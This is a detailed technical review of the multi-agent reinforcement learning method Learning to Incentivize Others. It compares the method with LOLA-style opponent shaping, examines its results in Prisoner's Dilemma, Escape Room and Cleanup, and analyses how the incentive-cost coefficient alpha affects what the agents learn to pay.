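LIO's closest predecessor is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2017. A LOLA agent also differentiates through another agent's learning step, but it can't give other agents rewards, so it can influence their learning only through its actions in the game.

An ordinary learner increases its expected return *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the opponent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent increases

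*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the learning step it expects the opponent to take next. Foerster and colleagues approximate this for small steps, and arrive at an update with two parts. One is the ordinary gradient of *V*₁ with respect to θ₁. The other multiplies the effect of θ₂ on *V*₁ by a mixed second derivative, ∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂, which describes how the agent's own behaviour changes the direction in which the opponent learns.

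In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) prove that this structure is general. If an agent's parameters influence an opponent's internal state, and the opponent updates that state by a differentiable rule, the gradient of the agent's objective is always the sum of a direct term and a shaping term. The shaping term is the effect of the agent's parameters on the opponent's state multiplied by the effect of that state on the agent's objective. In LOLA, the state is the opponent's policy parameters, and both terms come from the agent's own policy. The formula also covers LIO if the agent's parameters are those of its incentive function. These parameters have no direct effect on the agent's extrinsic return, so the direct term contains only the cost of the incentives, and their whole benefit is in the shaping term.

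In the memoryless Prisoner's Dilemma without payments, the recipient's payoff is −2 + 2*p* − *q*. No term contains both *p* and *q*, so the mixed derivative is zero, and a LOLA agent learns to defect exactly as an independent learner does. The recipient gains 1 by defecting whatever the value of *p*. A payment adds the term *m*_C *q*, whose mixed derivative in *m*_C and *q* is 1, so the incentiviser can use *m*_C to influence what the recipient learns.

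LOLA needs repeated play with memory to change what its opponent gains by cooperating. An agent that remembers the last round can make its own cooperation depend on whether the opponent cooperated. With one round of memory and exact gradients, Foerster and colleagues' LOLA agents played tit-for-tat about 81% of the time, compared with about 21% for independent learners. The LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 they would get from full cooperation.

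A policy that also has to influence others may have to give up actions it would otherwise take. For example, a tit-for-tat player must defect in response to a defection, even if it would otherwise have acted differently in that round. A LIO agent can use its policy to collect apples and its incentive function to influence its partner, but it needs a channel through which to give the partner rewards.

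The two methods also differ in timing. LOLA computes its update from a learning step that the opponent has not yet taken. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can go wrong. A LOLA agent assumes that the opponent's next step will already respond to the agent's new parameters, but the opponent cannot see them until the step after. The paper's example is a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite ways. With *x* and *y* as the force each puts into the pedals, the first rider wants to minimise (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x* and the second (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*. Each prefers to pedal forwards, but both lose if they push against each other too hard. Independent learners can settle at any point where *x* + *y* = 1. Two LOLA riders each push harder, expecting the other to yield, which the paper calls "arrogant" behaviour, and both end up worse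 off.

LIO measures the effect of its incentives after the recipients have updated their policies, which Yang and colleagues give as a reason for its lower variance. This does not fully solve the problem of simultaneous learning, because when several agents give incentives, each computes its update as if the others' incentive functions were fixed.

LIO and LOLA also have a smaller mathematical difference. Differentiating LOLA's objective in full gives an extra term, because the agent's own parameters also affect how much it gains from a given shift in the opponent's policy. Foerster and colleagues omitted this term, but Letcher and colleagues restored it and made it central to a more stable version of the method. In LIO the corresponding term is zero, because an agent's incentive function affects its own extrinsic reward only through what others learn.

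In other respects LIO shares LOLA's limits. According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), LOLA assumes that the agent knows the opponent's learning rule, relies on higher-order derivatives that are noisy to estimate, and considers only the immediate effect on the opponent's updates. LIO's second episode helps with the noise, but the other two limits remain.

### What an incentiviser must know

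In the basic version of LIO, each incentiviser has a perfect model of the other agents' parameters and gradients. It can copy a recipient's policy, apply the recipient's update to the copy and differentiate the result. Such a model is easy to provide in a simulation where one program runs every agent, but is unlikely to be available in other settings.

Yang and colleagues therefore also built a decentralised version, in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their behaviour. At the end of an episode, it looks for the parameters under which the recipient's observed actions would have been most probable:

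θⱼ (estimated) = argmax Σₜ log π(*a*ⱼ(*t*) | *o*ⱼ(*t*))

The reward-giving agent then applies a simulated learning step to its estimate of the recipient's policy and adjusts its incentive function as if the recipient had taken that step. Foerster and colleagues had used the same kind of estimate for LOLA, and it made LOLA less effective. In the Coin game, where picking up coins of one's own colour is the cooperative choice, LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters chose their own colour about 80% of the time. Agents that had to estimate the parameters did so about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for picking up coins indiscriminately. A neural network's parameters can't be determined from behaviour alone, because many different settings produce the same actions, and errors in the estimate add noise and bias to the gradient.

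Estimating the policy removes only one item from the list of things the incentiviser needs:

- **The others' actions,** which are inputs to the incentive function.
- **The others' observations,** since a policy is a rule for acting on what an agent observes, and an action alone does not reveal the rule.
- **The others' rewards,** including payments from third parties, to work out what each recipient will learn.
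- **The others' learning rule and learning rate.** The incentiviser must know that the recipients learn by reinforcement, and roughly how fast.
- **A channel for payments.** Recipients must add what they are given to their own reward, and LIO does not let them refuse it.

When recipients use the plain policy gradient, agent *i* needs their extrinsic rewards only to find their updated policies. Changing the incentives that agent *i* gives a recipient changes only that part of the recipient's return, so the extrinsic reward drops out of the first factor of the chain rule. Agent *i* evaluates the second factor at the recipient's updated policy, which it could in principle estimate from the recipient's behaviour in the new episode, without using the extrinsic reward.

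An error in the partner's assumed learning rate, β, matters most when payments are costly, because β multiplies the estimated benefit of paying but not the cost. An incentiviser that assumes twice its partner's true learning rate will double its estimate of each payment's benefit.

Yang and colleagues argue that these requirements are reasonable because anyone who wants to reward others rationally needs such observations anyway. This is convincing for actions, since an employer cannot pay for work without some sign that it was done, but less convincing for the other requirements. An employer can set a wage without seeing what the worker sees or knowing all of the worker's other income, and few employers could say how fast a worker learns. Altmann and colleagues describe LIO as a method for full observability, and they do not consider methods that need access to opponents' parameters suited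 to decentralised social dilemmas.

A central authority might obtain this information more easily than a participant could. Yang, Wang and colleagues moved the incentive function to such an authority, which sets payments or taxes for everyone and tries to raise total welfare. The agents no longer need to run LIO themselves, but they do have to learn by gradient from rewards that depend smoothly on the incentives. The authority still uses a replica of each agent's update to calculate its own update, and the method requires an authority that the agents accept.

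*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative that needs much less information than LOLA, LIO and several of their successors, which require information about opponents at every update. The alternative is a neural network trained to serve as an agent's learning rule. After each match, the network takes as input the agent's own record of the match, including the opponent's visible actions and the agent's rewards, and outputs changes to the agent's policy. After training, it has no access to the opponent's parameters, rewards or learning rule. In tournaments on four repeated two-player games and the Coin game, the learned rule had the best average score, ahead of methods that observed their opponents' policies or parameters.

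Lee and colleagues' agent influences others through its actions, as LOLA does, and cannot give them rewards. Their result makes it plausible that an agent could learn from its own experience alone how to reward others, but they did not test this. Such an agent would also have to be trained in advance against a suitable range of partners, whereas LIO agents start untrained and learn with the partners they have.

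## What did Learning to Incentivize Others achieve in its own tests?

In 2020, Yang and colleagues tested LIO in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Escape Room and Cleanup. Groups of LIO agents came close to the highest possible total reward in all three games, although each agent learned to raise only its own reward. The results for the first two games come from 20 training runs per method, and those for Cleanup from 5.

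### Prisoner's Dilemma

The agents remembered the previous round, as in Foerster and colleagues' LOLA tests, and trained for 60,000 five-round episodes. Two LIO agents reached a joint reward of about −2 per round, which is what two cooperators get. LOLA agents do about as well without rewarding each other, so LIO has no clear advantage in this game. The test mainly confirms that the result proved for exact gradients also holds for agents that learn from sampled play and cannot give negative rewards. Memory alone does not explain the cooperation, because Foerster and colleagues' independent learners had the same memory and still defected.

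Yang and colleagues also paired a LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, which could receive rewards but not give them. The ordinary learner learned to cooperate and the LIO agent learned to defect, giving a joint reward of about −3. Excluding incentives, the LIO agent got 0, the best payoff in the game, and its partner got −3, the worst. The formulas predict this outcome. The rewards the LIO agent gives make cooperation worthwhile for its partner, but the partner can't reward the LIO agent for cooperating, so the LIO agent learns to defect, as any independent learner would.

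The partner's reward depends on the size of the incentive it receives. It learns to cooperate if it gets slightly more than 1 for doing so, which leaves it with about −2, the same as under mutual defection. If that incentive were deducted from the LIO agent's reward, the LIO agent would end with about −1, the same as under mutual cooperation. The LIO agent therefore keeps the whole improvement in the joint reward, from −4 to −3, when it gives the smallest incentive that works. In the actual test, nothing was deducted because α was 0. Mutual cooperation between two LIO agents therefore depends on both being able to give incentives.

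### Escape Room

In the standard Escape Room, all agents have the same options, and the rules don't assign them roles. In 50,000 episodes, LIO agents settled near the best possible total reward of 9 with two agents and 8 with three. One agent learned to go through the door and rewarded the other agent or agents for going to the lever. The decentralised version of LIO, in which agents estimate each other's policies from behaviour, also solved both games but learned more slowly.

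Ordinary policy-gradient learners failed. They either stayed at the start or went straight to the closed door, and their total reward was negative. Yang and colleagues also tested two groups of policy-gradient learners that could give gifts. One group could give a fixed amount, set at 2, 1.5 or 1.1, and the other could choose any amount up to 2. Both groups, and LOLA agents with the same gift actions, solved the game in some runs but not in others. Yang and colleagues attribute LOLA's failures to the lack of a second episode and to its use of one policy for both moving and giving.

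The asymmetric version, with one door agent and one lever agent, is a cleaner test of whether an agent can influence a partner that does not use LIO. The door agent loses 1 at every step when its partner does not pull the lever. The lever agent loses 1 for moving and can never earn a positive reward from the environment. Yang and colleagues made the lever agent an ordinary learner and changed only the method used by the door agent:

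| Method used by the door agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | The lever agent stays put, and the door agent loses 1 at every step |
| Policy gradient with gifts | No cooperation |
| LOLA with gifts | Cooperation in 2 of 20 runs |
| LIO | Total reward near the maximum of 9 |

A gift-giving agent that updated its policy only after many of its partner's episodes also improved, though much more slowly than LIO.

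LIO's near-perfect total reward of 9 went almost entirely to the agent at the door. The lever agent's average reward, including the incentives it received, ended up between −1 and 0, so it would have done better by never moving. Yang and colleagues explain that the incentives had to exceed the lever agent's loss of 1 only early in training. By the time they fell below 1, the lever agent had a strong habit of pulling the lever and was exploring less and less, so it rarely stayed put and had little chance to learn that this was now better.

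### Cleanup

Cleanup is the hardest of the three games because an agent has to learn how to move, clean and harvest before it can learn whom to reward. Yang and colleagues simplified it considerably for their tests with two agents. The table compares their settings with those of the original game, as described by Hughes and colleagues.

| | Original game | 7×7 map | 10×10 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5 | 2 | 2 |
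| What each agent sees | 15×15 squares around it | Whole map | Whole map |
| Highest chance of apple growth | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Share of river covered by waste at which apples stop growing | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Agents can turn | Yes | No | No |
| Agents can penalise each other | Yes | No | No |

The fixed facing direction makes the game harder, but apples grow faster than in the original, and both agents can always see the state of the river. Agents have no beam for penalising each other, so they can't force a free-rider to help, and any extra cooperation among LIO agents must come from rewards.

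Besides the picture of the map, the incentive function's input also included a signal showing which agents had just fired their cleaning beams. This helped because the function did not have to discover from raw actions that firing the beam was the relevant action, although it still had to learn whether a shot had removed any waste.

All the methods in Cleanup used actor-critic learning. This is a form of policy-gradient learning in which a second network estimates future reward to make the updates less noisy. Yang and colleagues compared LIO with ordinary actor-critic agents, two kinds of actor-critic agents that could make gifts, and agents with the built-in guilt designed by Hughes and colleagues. They also trained a centralised learner to maximise both agents' total reward, to estimate the best achievable score.

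On both maps, LIO agents collected clearly more apples than the ordinary and guilt-averse agents, and approached the score of the centralised learner. One LIO agent specialised in cleaning the river, while the other gathered almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The ordinary agents also learned to clean, but then both competed for the apples. The project's web page, *Learning to Incentive Other Learning Agents*, has videos of this behaviour and describes the guilt-averse agents as cooperating to some extent without fully specialising.

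LIO therefore mainly improved efficiency in this version of Cleanup. Selfish agents already produced some apples, and LIO agents produced more because neither wasted time on the other's job. LIO's tests on small maps do not show whether it could help a group whose selfish learners get no apples, as in the larger version tested by Guo and colleagues.

A later result raises doubts about even the smaller claim. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, introduced a method in which agents learn to mix their own rewards with those of others, and tested it on the same small version of Cleanup. Their ordinary actor-critic agents, with untuned default settings, reached the maximum total reward, while Yang and colleagues' ordinary agents had fallen well short of it. Gemp and colleagues call the game "restricted" and point to its fast-growing apples and fixed facing direction. They do not explain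 why the two sets of actor-critic agents scored so differently. But if selfish learners can solve the game with suitable settings, a high score is weak evidence that LIO overcame a social dilemma.

Gemp and colleagues' finding casts doubt on how much of the increase in total reward required LIO's payments, but the payments could still have had an effect. The LIO harvester learned to pay for cleaning, and its partner became a specialist cleaner that collected few apples for itself, which would be a poor choice without the payments.

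The comparisons with the other two kinds of agent have weaknesses too. Yang and colleagues tuned exploration and learning rates separately for each method, but list no such search for the strength of guilt. They set it to 0.05, which worked best for Hughes and colleagues in the original five-agent game but may not be best for two agents on a small map. The gift-giving agents lost as much reward as they gave away, while α was only 0.0001 for the LIO agents in Cleanup.

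Five runs per method is also a small number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports an experiment in which researchers trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves differed by a statistically significant amount, as if they came from different algorithms.

*CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, gives an idea of the usual margin of error. The 95% confidence interval extended about 22% of the average score to either side with five runs, 40% with three, and 90% with two. A narrow interval can also mislead. On two of the eight tasks, three runs gave a narrower interval than 20 did because the first few happened to have similar scores.

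Both findings come from single-agent tasks, so the figures may not apply exactly to Cleanup. The findings suggest that five runs are too few to reliably rank methods with similar scores, such as LIO and the centralised learner. The difference between LIO and Yang and colleagues' own actor-critic agents is better supported, because the agents differed in behaviour as well as in score.

### What the agents learned to pay for

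A high total reward does not by itself show that an incentive function rewards the right actions, so Yang and colleagues recorded the incentives each agent received for each action during training. In Escape Room, they grouped the agents by whether they usually went to the lever or the door at the end of training, then looked back at the incentives each group had received.

The lever agents received rewards for going to the lever and almost nothing for other actions. Door agents also received rewards at first when they went to the lever, but these shrank towards zero. A lever agent gains little by attracting the door agent to the lever, so the cost of giving the reward outweighs the benefit, and its incentive function learns to stop giving it.

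One reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper questioned this account of the three-agent game because the plot seemed to show both types of agent receiving similar incentives for going to the lever. Yang and colleagues replied that the difference was visible by episode 50,000, when lever agents still received between 0.5 and 1 and door agents received practically nothing. The roles and incentives thus took most of training to separate. An incentive of 0.5 to 1 is no more than a lever agent loses by going to the lever. This fits the asymmetric game, where the recipient kept cooperating out of habit after the incentives had become too small to justify it.

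LIO agents did not reward their partners in every episode. Yang and colleagues suggest that a reward may be unnecessary in some episodes because the partner's policy already makes pulling the lever likely enough.

In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues tested the harvester's incentive function directly. At intervals during training, they placed the harvester with three partners whose behaviour they had programmed by hand:

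- One moved around in the river without cleaning.
- One fired its cleaning beam and removed waste.
- One fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste.

After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes on the 7×7 map, the harvester gave clearly more reward to the partner that removed waste than to the one that fired and missed. It had learned to reward removing waste, not just firing. After 40,000 episodes, however, it also rewarded the partner that missed.

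Another reviewer asked why. Yang and colleagues answered that the harvester's real partner had by then become a consistent cleaner that hardly ever missed, so the incentive function may have "forgotten" the difference. This is plausible because LIO updates the incentive function using only the rewards that the agent gives in actual play. If the partner never misses, the harvester never gives the reward for missing. That reward then adds nothing to the total the harvester gives away and has no effect on what the partner learns, so neither part of the objective corrects it. Meanwhile, successful shots keep changing the same network. A successful shot and a miss produce the same signal that the partner has fired, so a change in the reward for one can easily spread to the other.

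The error did little harm during training, because the partner was not firing at clean water. It could matter if the harvester met a new partner, which might fire at clean water and still earn rewards.

### The role of exploration

To fix this, Yang and colleagues suggest keeping all agents exploring. If the cleaner occasionally misses, the harvester continues to see the results of misses, and its incentive function still has to distinguish them from successful cleaning. The incentives in Escape Room support this idea. LIO agents in that game kept taking random actions at least 10% of the time, and their incentive functions kept rewarding the right actions. In Cleanup, the minimum was only 5%. But the two games differ in many other ways, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether more exploration in Cleanup would remove the error.

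More exploration also has drawbacks, because random actions lower the agents' rewards and can lead agents to reward the wrong behaviour. Near episode 30,000 on the 7×7 map, an agent that had been consistently cleaning stopped for a while. Yang and colleagues attribute such lapses to continual exploration, since an agent that tries something else may happen to be rewarded for it.

Yang and colleagues tuned the exploration settings for each method over the same kinds of ranges, so LIO did not win merely because it alone was tuned. But they tuned these settings for the recipients as well as the incentivisers. An agent trying to influence someone else's learning program could not set how often that program explores.

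### The reviewers' concern about scale

The experiments in the original submission used at most three agents. One reviewer worried that LIO's two levels of learning would become inefficient in larger groups. The reviewer asked for tests with five, seven or ten agents, and suggested Cleanup with five or seven.

Yang and colleagues replied with a five-agent Escape Room in which three agents must hold the lever. The LIO agents reached the best possible total of 17, with two agents earning 10 each at the door and three losing 1 each. Yang and colleagues also pointed out that an incentiviser's calculations grow only in proportion to the number of recipients. The reviewer raised the paper's score.

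This answers part of the concern. With two agents at the door, each could have left the other to reward the three at the lever, and the group still found the best outcome. But Escape Room has only three places and lasts at most five steps, so it is obvious whom to reward, and the benefit arrives quickly. Yang and colleagues did not add a Cleanup test with more agents. In a larger Cleanup game, an agent giving rewards would have to work out which of several cleaners had made a difference while all their policies were changing. The number of calculations might still grow slowly, but the estimates could become much noisier.

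The same reviewer had asked how LIO compared with Social Influence, a 2019 method that rewards agents for affecting one another's actions. The code for Social Influence was not public, so Yang and colleagues compared published scores. In the original five-agent Cleanup, guilt-averse agents had scored about 250 after 160 million steps, and Social Influence agents about 200 after 300 million. Since LIO had beaten guilt-averse agents in the small version of Cleanup, they inferred that it would compare well with Social Influence.

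That inference is weak because it assumes that methods rank the same when the number of agents, map size and apple growth all change. Guilt may be more useful in the original game, where Hughes and colleagues found that in groups of five guilt-averse agents, two ended up doing most of the cleaning. The reviewer still described the comparison as an additional experiment when raising the score. Yang and colleagues left larger populations to future work, noting that social norms might then change how agents respond to incentives.

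## Why can the cost of giving push incentives to zero too early?

A LIO agent bears the cost of its incentives from the first update, but gains nothing from them until the recipients have changed their behaviour. Yang and colleagues explain in an appendix that the cost immediately pushes the incentives towards zero at the start of training, while the incentiviser and the recipients both still need time to learn what the incentives do. If the cost coefficient α is too large, the incentive function ends up giving no reward for any action. If α is zero, the agent may keep giving useless incentives because they carry no penalty. Yang and colleagues call α a sensitive parameter and found that 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well. At these values, an agent loses a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of what it gives.

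The first payments also do little to encourage cooperation. An untrained incentive function usually starts near the middle of its range. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the maximum is 3, an agent would therefore begin by paying about 1.5 for cooperating and about 1.5 for defecting. To make cooperation worthwhile, it has to pay over 1 more for cooperating than for defecting. Meanwhile, the cost lowers both payments. Once the payment for cooperating drops below 1, the difference is too small even if the agent pays nothing for defecting.

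### How large can the cost be?

Yang and colleagues do not calculate a limit for α, but the Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough to work one out. The calculation below uses their settings and assumes that the players do not remember earlier rounds, that both learn from exact gradients, and that the incentiviser can adjust each payment separately.

As before, *p* and *q* are the incentiviser's and the recipient's probabilities of cooperating, and *m*_C and *m*_D are the payments for cooperating and defecting. In the earlier proof, the recipient adjusted *q* directly. Here the recipient has a logistic policy, *q* = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is closer to a neural network because it keeps *q* between 0 and 1 and slows learning near either end. *K* is the sum of the discounts over an episode, so a payoff of 1 in every round is worth *K*.

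1. The recipient's expected return is *K*(−2 + 2*p* − *q* + *m*_C *q* + *m*_D(1 − *q*)).
2. A small change in θ changes *q* by *q*(1 − *q*) times as much, so one learning step moves θ by β*Kq*(1 − *q*)(*m*_C − *m*_D − 1).
3. Raising *m*_C by a small amount δ therefore raises the new θ by β*Kq*(1 − *q*)δ, and the new *q* by about β*Kq*²(1 − *q*)²δ.
4. Each unit of *q* is worth 2*K* to the incentiviser over the next episode, so it gains 2β*K*²*q*²(1 − *q*)²δ.
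5. The recipient cooperates in a fraction *q* of the rounds, so the higher payment adds *Kq*δ to the incentive cost, which counts as α*Kq*δ.

The payment for cooperating grows only if the gain in step 4 exceeds the charge in step 5, which means

α < 2β*Kq*(1 − *q*)²

The payment for defecting always shrinks, because it costs something and makes the recipient less cooperative.

Yang and colleagues used a learning rate β of 0.001, episodes of five rounds and a discount factor of 0.99, which makes *K* about 4.9. The table gives the limit on α for several values of *q*. The last column shows how many episodes a change in the recipient's behaviour must last to offset the full cost of giving a slightly larger incentive in one episode.

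| Recipient's probability of cooperating (*q*) | Highest α at which the payment grows | Episodes needed to repay the full price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,400 |
| 0.10 | 0.0008 | 1,260 |
| 0.33 | 0.0015 | 690 |
| 0.50 | 0.0012 | 820 |
| 0.90 | 0.00009 | 11,300 |

At *q* = 0.5, full price is roughly 800 times the limit. An incentiviser that weighed its payments at full price would learn to stop paying even at the most favourable value of *q*. The limit is close to the two values that Yang and colleagues found to work, but this calculation covers one small game and cannot explain the settings they needed elsewhere.

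The limit is so low because β multiplies the benefit but not the cost. LIO measures the benefit after a single learning step, and a slow learner changes very little in one step. Halving β halves the highest workable α, even though a slow learner would be worth as much to the incentiviser as a fast one once it cooperated. The right value of α therefore depends on how fast the recipient learns as well as on what its cooperation is worth.

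### How a collapse feeds itself

An α that is low enough at the start can become too high later. Suppose α is 0.0005 and *q* starts at 0.5. The limit is then 0.0012, so the payment for cooperating grows. But the recipient keeps learning to defect until the gap between the two payments exceeds 1. If *q* falls to about 0.06, the limit drops below 0.0005 and the payment starts to shrink. The incentiviser has to widen the gap before that happens. With no gap, *q* would take a little over 4,000 episodes to fall that far.

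The limit falls at low *q* because the incentiviser learns about a payment only when the recipient takes the action that earns it, and because a single step barely changes a logistic policy near zero. Sampled play makes this worse because the incentiviser has to estimate the benefit, though not the cost, from a few noisy episodes, and in many of those a mostly selfish recipient never cooperates.

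Payments also shrink when the recipient already cooperates most of the time. With α at 0.0001, the payment for cooperating grows only while *q* is between about 0.01 and 0.89. Above that, it shrinks because making the recipient more cooperative would gain too little, and LIO gives the incentiviser no credit for keeping the recipient as cooperative as it already is. Similarly, in Escape Room, payments to lever agents fell below what those agents lost by going to the lever.

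Cooperation can continue long after the payments stop. If the incentiviser stopped paying when *q* was 0.9, the recipient would take about 2,700 episodes to drift back to 0.5. Starting from 0.99, it would take about 22,000. A training run can therefore end with the recipient still cooperating even though the payments no longer make it worthwhile.

### Full price can still be worth paying

A gift is always a loss to the giver within a single round, but not necessarily over many episodes. The recipient's cooperation is worth 2 per round to the incentiviser and requires a gift of just over 1, so the incentiviser still gains almost 1 per round.

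The incentiviser has to wait for that profit. Suppose it gives a reward of 1.5 for every cooperative act from the beginning, bearing the full cost, and the recipient starts at *q* = 0.5. Under the same assumptions, for about the first 1,500 episodes it earns less per episode than an agent that never gives rewards. Its total earnings catch up after about 4,000 episodes and are higher from then on. Yang and colleagues trained their agents on this game for 60,000 episodes, so an incentiviser bearing the full cost would have had plenty of time to profit.

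LIO's update would never detect this, because it compares the whole cost of giving an incentive with the benefit in only one later episode. The incentives fall to zero because of a fault in how the agent learns, so their collapse doesn't show whether giving them would have been a good idea.

### The settings Yang and colleagues used

The three games had very different values of α:

| Game | α | Recipient's learning rate (β) | How the cost entered training |
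|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 0.001 | It did not |
| Cleanup | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | In one objective with the benefit |
| Escape Room | 1.0 | 0.0001 | Through a separate optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.0001 against 0.001 for the benefit |

The separate optimiser changes what α means in Escape Room, even though the experiment appears to apply the full cost of giving. An optimiser is the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. Yang and colleagues trained the incentive function with Adam, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate.

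The size of the gradients cancels out of this calculation (Kingma and Ba, *Adam*, 2014). If all the gradients become a thousand times larger, so do the average and the number that divides it, and the steps stay the same. The steps are also never much larger than the learning rate.

In Escape Room, α multiplied every gradient that went into the separate optimiser for the cost. Setting α to 0.001 or 1,000 would have barely changed the training, and only through the tiny constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. The value of 1.0 therefore does not mean that the agents took the full cost of their incentives into account.

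The learning rates mattered instead. The cost could move each parameter by about 0.0001 per update, and the benefit by up to 0.001. Adam takes nearly full steps when successive gradients agree and smaller ones when they conflict. The cost always pushes payments down, so its gradients tend to agree, while the estimated benefit varies from episode to episode. Roughly, the benefit's tenfold higher learning rate allows it to outweigh the cost even when its gradients are much less consistent.

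The separate optimiser also removes the handicap in the worked example, where the recipient's learning rate β makes the benefit's gradients small. Adam rescales these gradients just as it rescales those of the cost, so how reliably the incentiviser can detect a benefit matters far more than the benefit's size. This probably explains why LIO could learn to give incentives in Escape Room with α nominally at 1.

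With a single optimiser, as in Cleanup, α sets the balance between cost and benefit because Adam rescales the two together. But this rescaling also makes the update depend more on which of the two is larger than on how much larger it is. If the cost is consistently a little larger than the benefit, Adam can lower the incentives about as fast as if the cost were a thousand times larger. This may partly explain why Yang and colleagues found their method so sensitive to α.

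In their 2021 method with a central authority, Yang, Wang and colleagues again gave the cost its own optimiser in Escape Room. They chose the learning rates by a random search that began with 128 combinations of settings and repeatedly dropped the worse half. The search selected learning rates of about 0.00006 for the cost and 0.0008 for the benefit, a ratio of about 1 to 13. Two separate searches therefore selected a learning rate for the cost that was roughly a tenth of the rate for the benefit.

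### Is a discounted payment a payment at all?

In Cleanup, a harvester could give its partner the maximum reward of 2 at each of the 50 steps in an episode, and the partner would learn from up to 100 in extra reward. With α at 0.0001, this would count as a loss of less than 0.01 for the harvester's incentive function, or a hundredth of the reward for one apple. Almost none of the partner's extra reward would come out of the harvester's own.

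Yang and colleagues charge the cost to the incentive function, arguing that the policy does not decide what to give. They do charge a gifting agent's policy, because that policy chooses the gifts. Yang, Wang and colleagues add that their method learns from the reward in the episode after the payments, so it cannot simply subtract the cost from the reward for the episode in which the authority makes them.

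These are good reasons to apply the cost to the incentive function, but they are irrelevant to how large the cost should be. The cost could apply only to the incentive function and still apply in full.

A better defence of a small α is that it compensates for LIO counting only the benefit in the next episode. Dividing the whole objective by α does not change which payments are best, so an incentive function with α at 0.0001 makes the same choices as one that counts the full cost and multiplies the next episode's benefit by 10,000. If the change in the recipient's behaviour really lasts 10,000 episodes, the small α fairly reflects what the payment is worth.

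How long the change lasts depends on what the recipient learns afterwards, which LIO does not measure. Yang and colleagues chose a weight of 0.0001 because it worked, but a weight chosen that way may also hide payments that never earn back their cost. Even if the weight is right for training, the results should still show what each agent has left after subtracting the full cost of its payments.

Whether that matters depends on what the reward stands for. One of the paper's reviewers asked what the currency might be in the real world, or even in a simulated one. If a single developer trains all the agents, a reward is just a number and can be free to give. If the agents belong to different owners and pay each other in money or computing time, someone has to supply whatever a recipient gains, and an agent that counts only a ten-thousandth of its spending could spend more than its owner can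 afford.

### Escape Room at full price

Deducting the full incentive from the giver's reward does not change the total reward in Escape Room, since the incentive only moves reward from one agent to another. Even after giving the maximum incentive of 2, the agent at the door keeps 8, far more than it could get with the door closed. With three agents, it would keep 7.8 after giving 1.1 to each of the two at the lever.

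Full-price payments are therefore easily affordable in this game, but LIO would still have trouble learning to make them with a single optimiser. In a simplified version where the agents choose only once, the agent at the door gains 10 when its partner goes to the lever, and the earlier derivation gives

α < 10β*q*(1 − *q*)²

With β at 0.0001 and *q* at 0.5, the limit on α is 0.000125. A true α of 1 would be 8,000 times the limit, and the effect of a payment would have to last 8,000 episodes to repay its full price. Yang and colleagues trained for 50,000 episodes, which was long enough for that. Their agents learned to pay, which is further evidence that the 1.0 in their settings did not function as a price.

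Yang, Wang and colleagues provide the clearest results that include the full cost of incentives, because they subtracted every incentive from the score when they tested their central authority. In a game with five agents, two of them at the lever, the best possible score is about 26, which is 30 for the agents at the door, minus 2 for going to the lever and slightly more than 2 in incentives. With ten agents and five at the lever, it is about 40. The authority came close to both scores. In a two-agent game, it gave slightly more than 1 for pulling the lever in most episodes and learned to give the agent at the door nothing.

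A cost that acts slowly during training can still lead to payments that are worth making at full cost. However, the authority was trying to raise the group's total reward, whereas a LIO agent has to profit from its own payments. Escape Room is also an unusually easy case, because a payment of just over 1 brings a return of 10.

The harvester's margin could be much thinner in Cleanup. An apple is worth 1, and the harvester can give its partner up to 2 for a single step of work. Total reward would again be the same if the harvester lost as much as it gave, but the harvester might give away more than it collected. Yang and colleagues plotted the incentives that cleaners received but did not subtract them from the harvester's apples. Their results therefore show that the pair did well together, but not whether the harvester gained by giving incentives.

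### The missing test of α

Another reviewer of the paper asked Yang and colleagues to vary α systematically and report what each agent received and how much the group earned. The reviewer suspected that agents settle into separate roles because the cost of giving rewards is high. If the cost were lower, lever agents might keep rewarding the agent at the door for coming to the lever, and the group would earn less.

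Yang and colleagues agreed that such a sweep would be informative but did not add one to the paper. Their Cleanup results are some evidence against the reviewer's suspicion, since clear roles emerged with α at only 0.0001, and by the end only harvesters were giving incentives. Any positive cost will eventually remove an incentive that brings no benefit. A very small α may therefore be enough to prevent waste, but finding out how small would require a sweep.

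Nobody appears to have published that sweep between 2020 and 2026. It would probably take little new programming, because the public code, *Learning to Incentivize Others*, keeps each game's settings in a configuration file and by default starts five runs of Escape Room with different random seeds.

No published method seems to adapt α during training, although Yang and colleagues listed this as an open question. They wanted a mechanism, either designed by hand or learned, to keep the cost from driving payments to zero before their effect is measurable. A year later, Chelărescu (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, still described the budgeting of incentives as an open choice that depends on the algorithm and the environment. In *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026), "adaptive" refers to a planner that learns the agents' unknown costs from how they respond to its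 incentives, rather than to adjusting α.

Other researchers have avoided the coefficient. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) criticizes LIO for requiring users to set the scale of its gifts by hand, which makes it hard to move from one environment to another. The paper's agents, called LASE, give away a share of the reward they have just earned and keep the rest, so a gift reduces the giver's reward by its full amount but can never exceed that reward.

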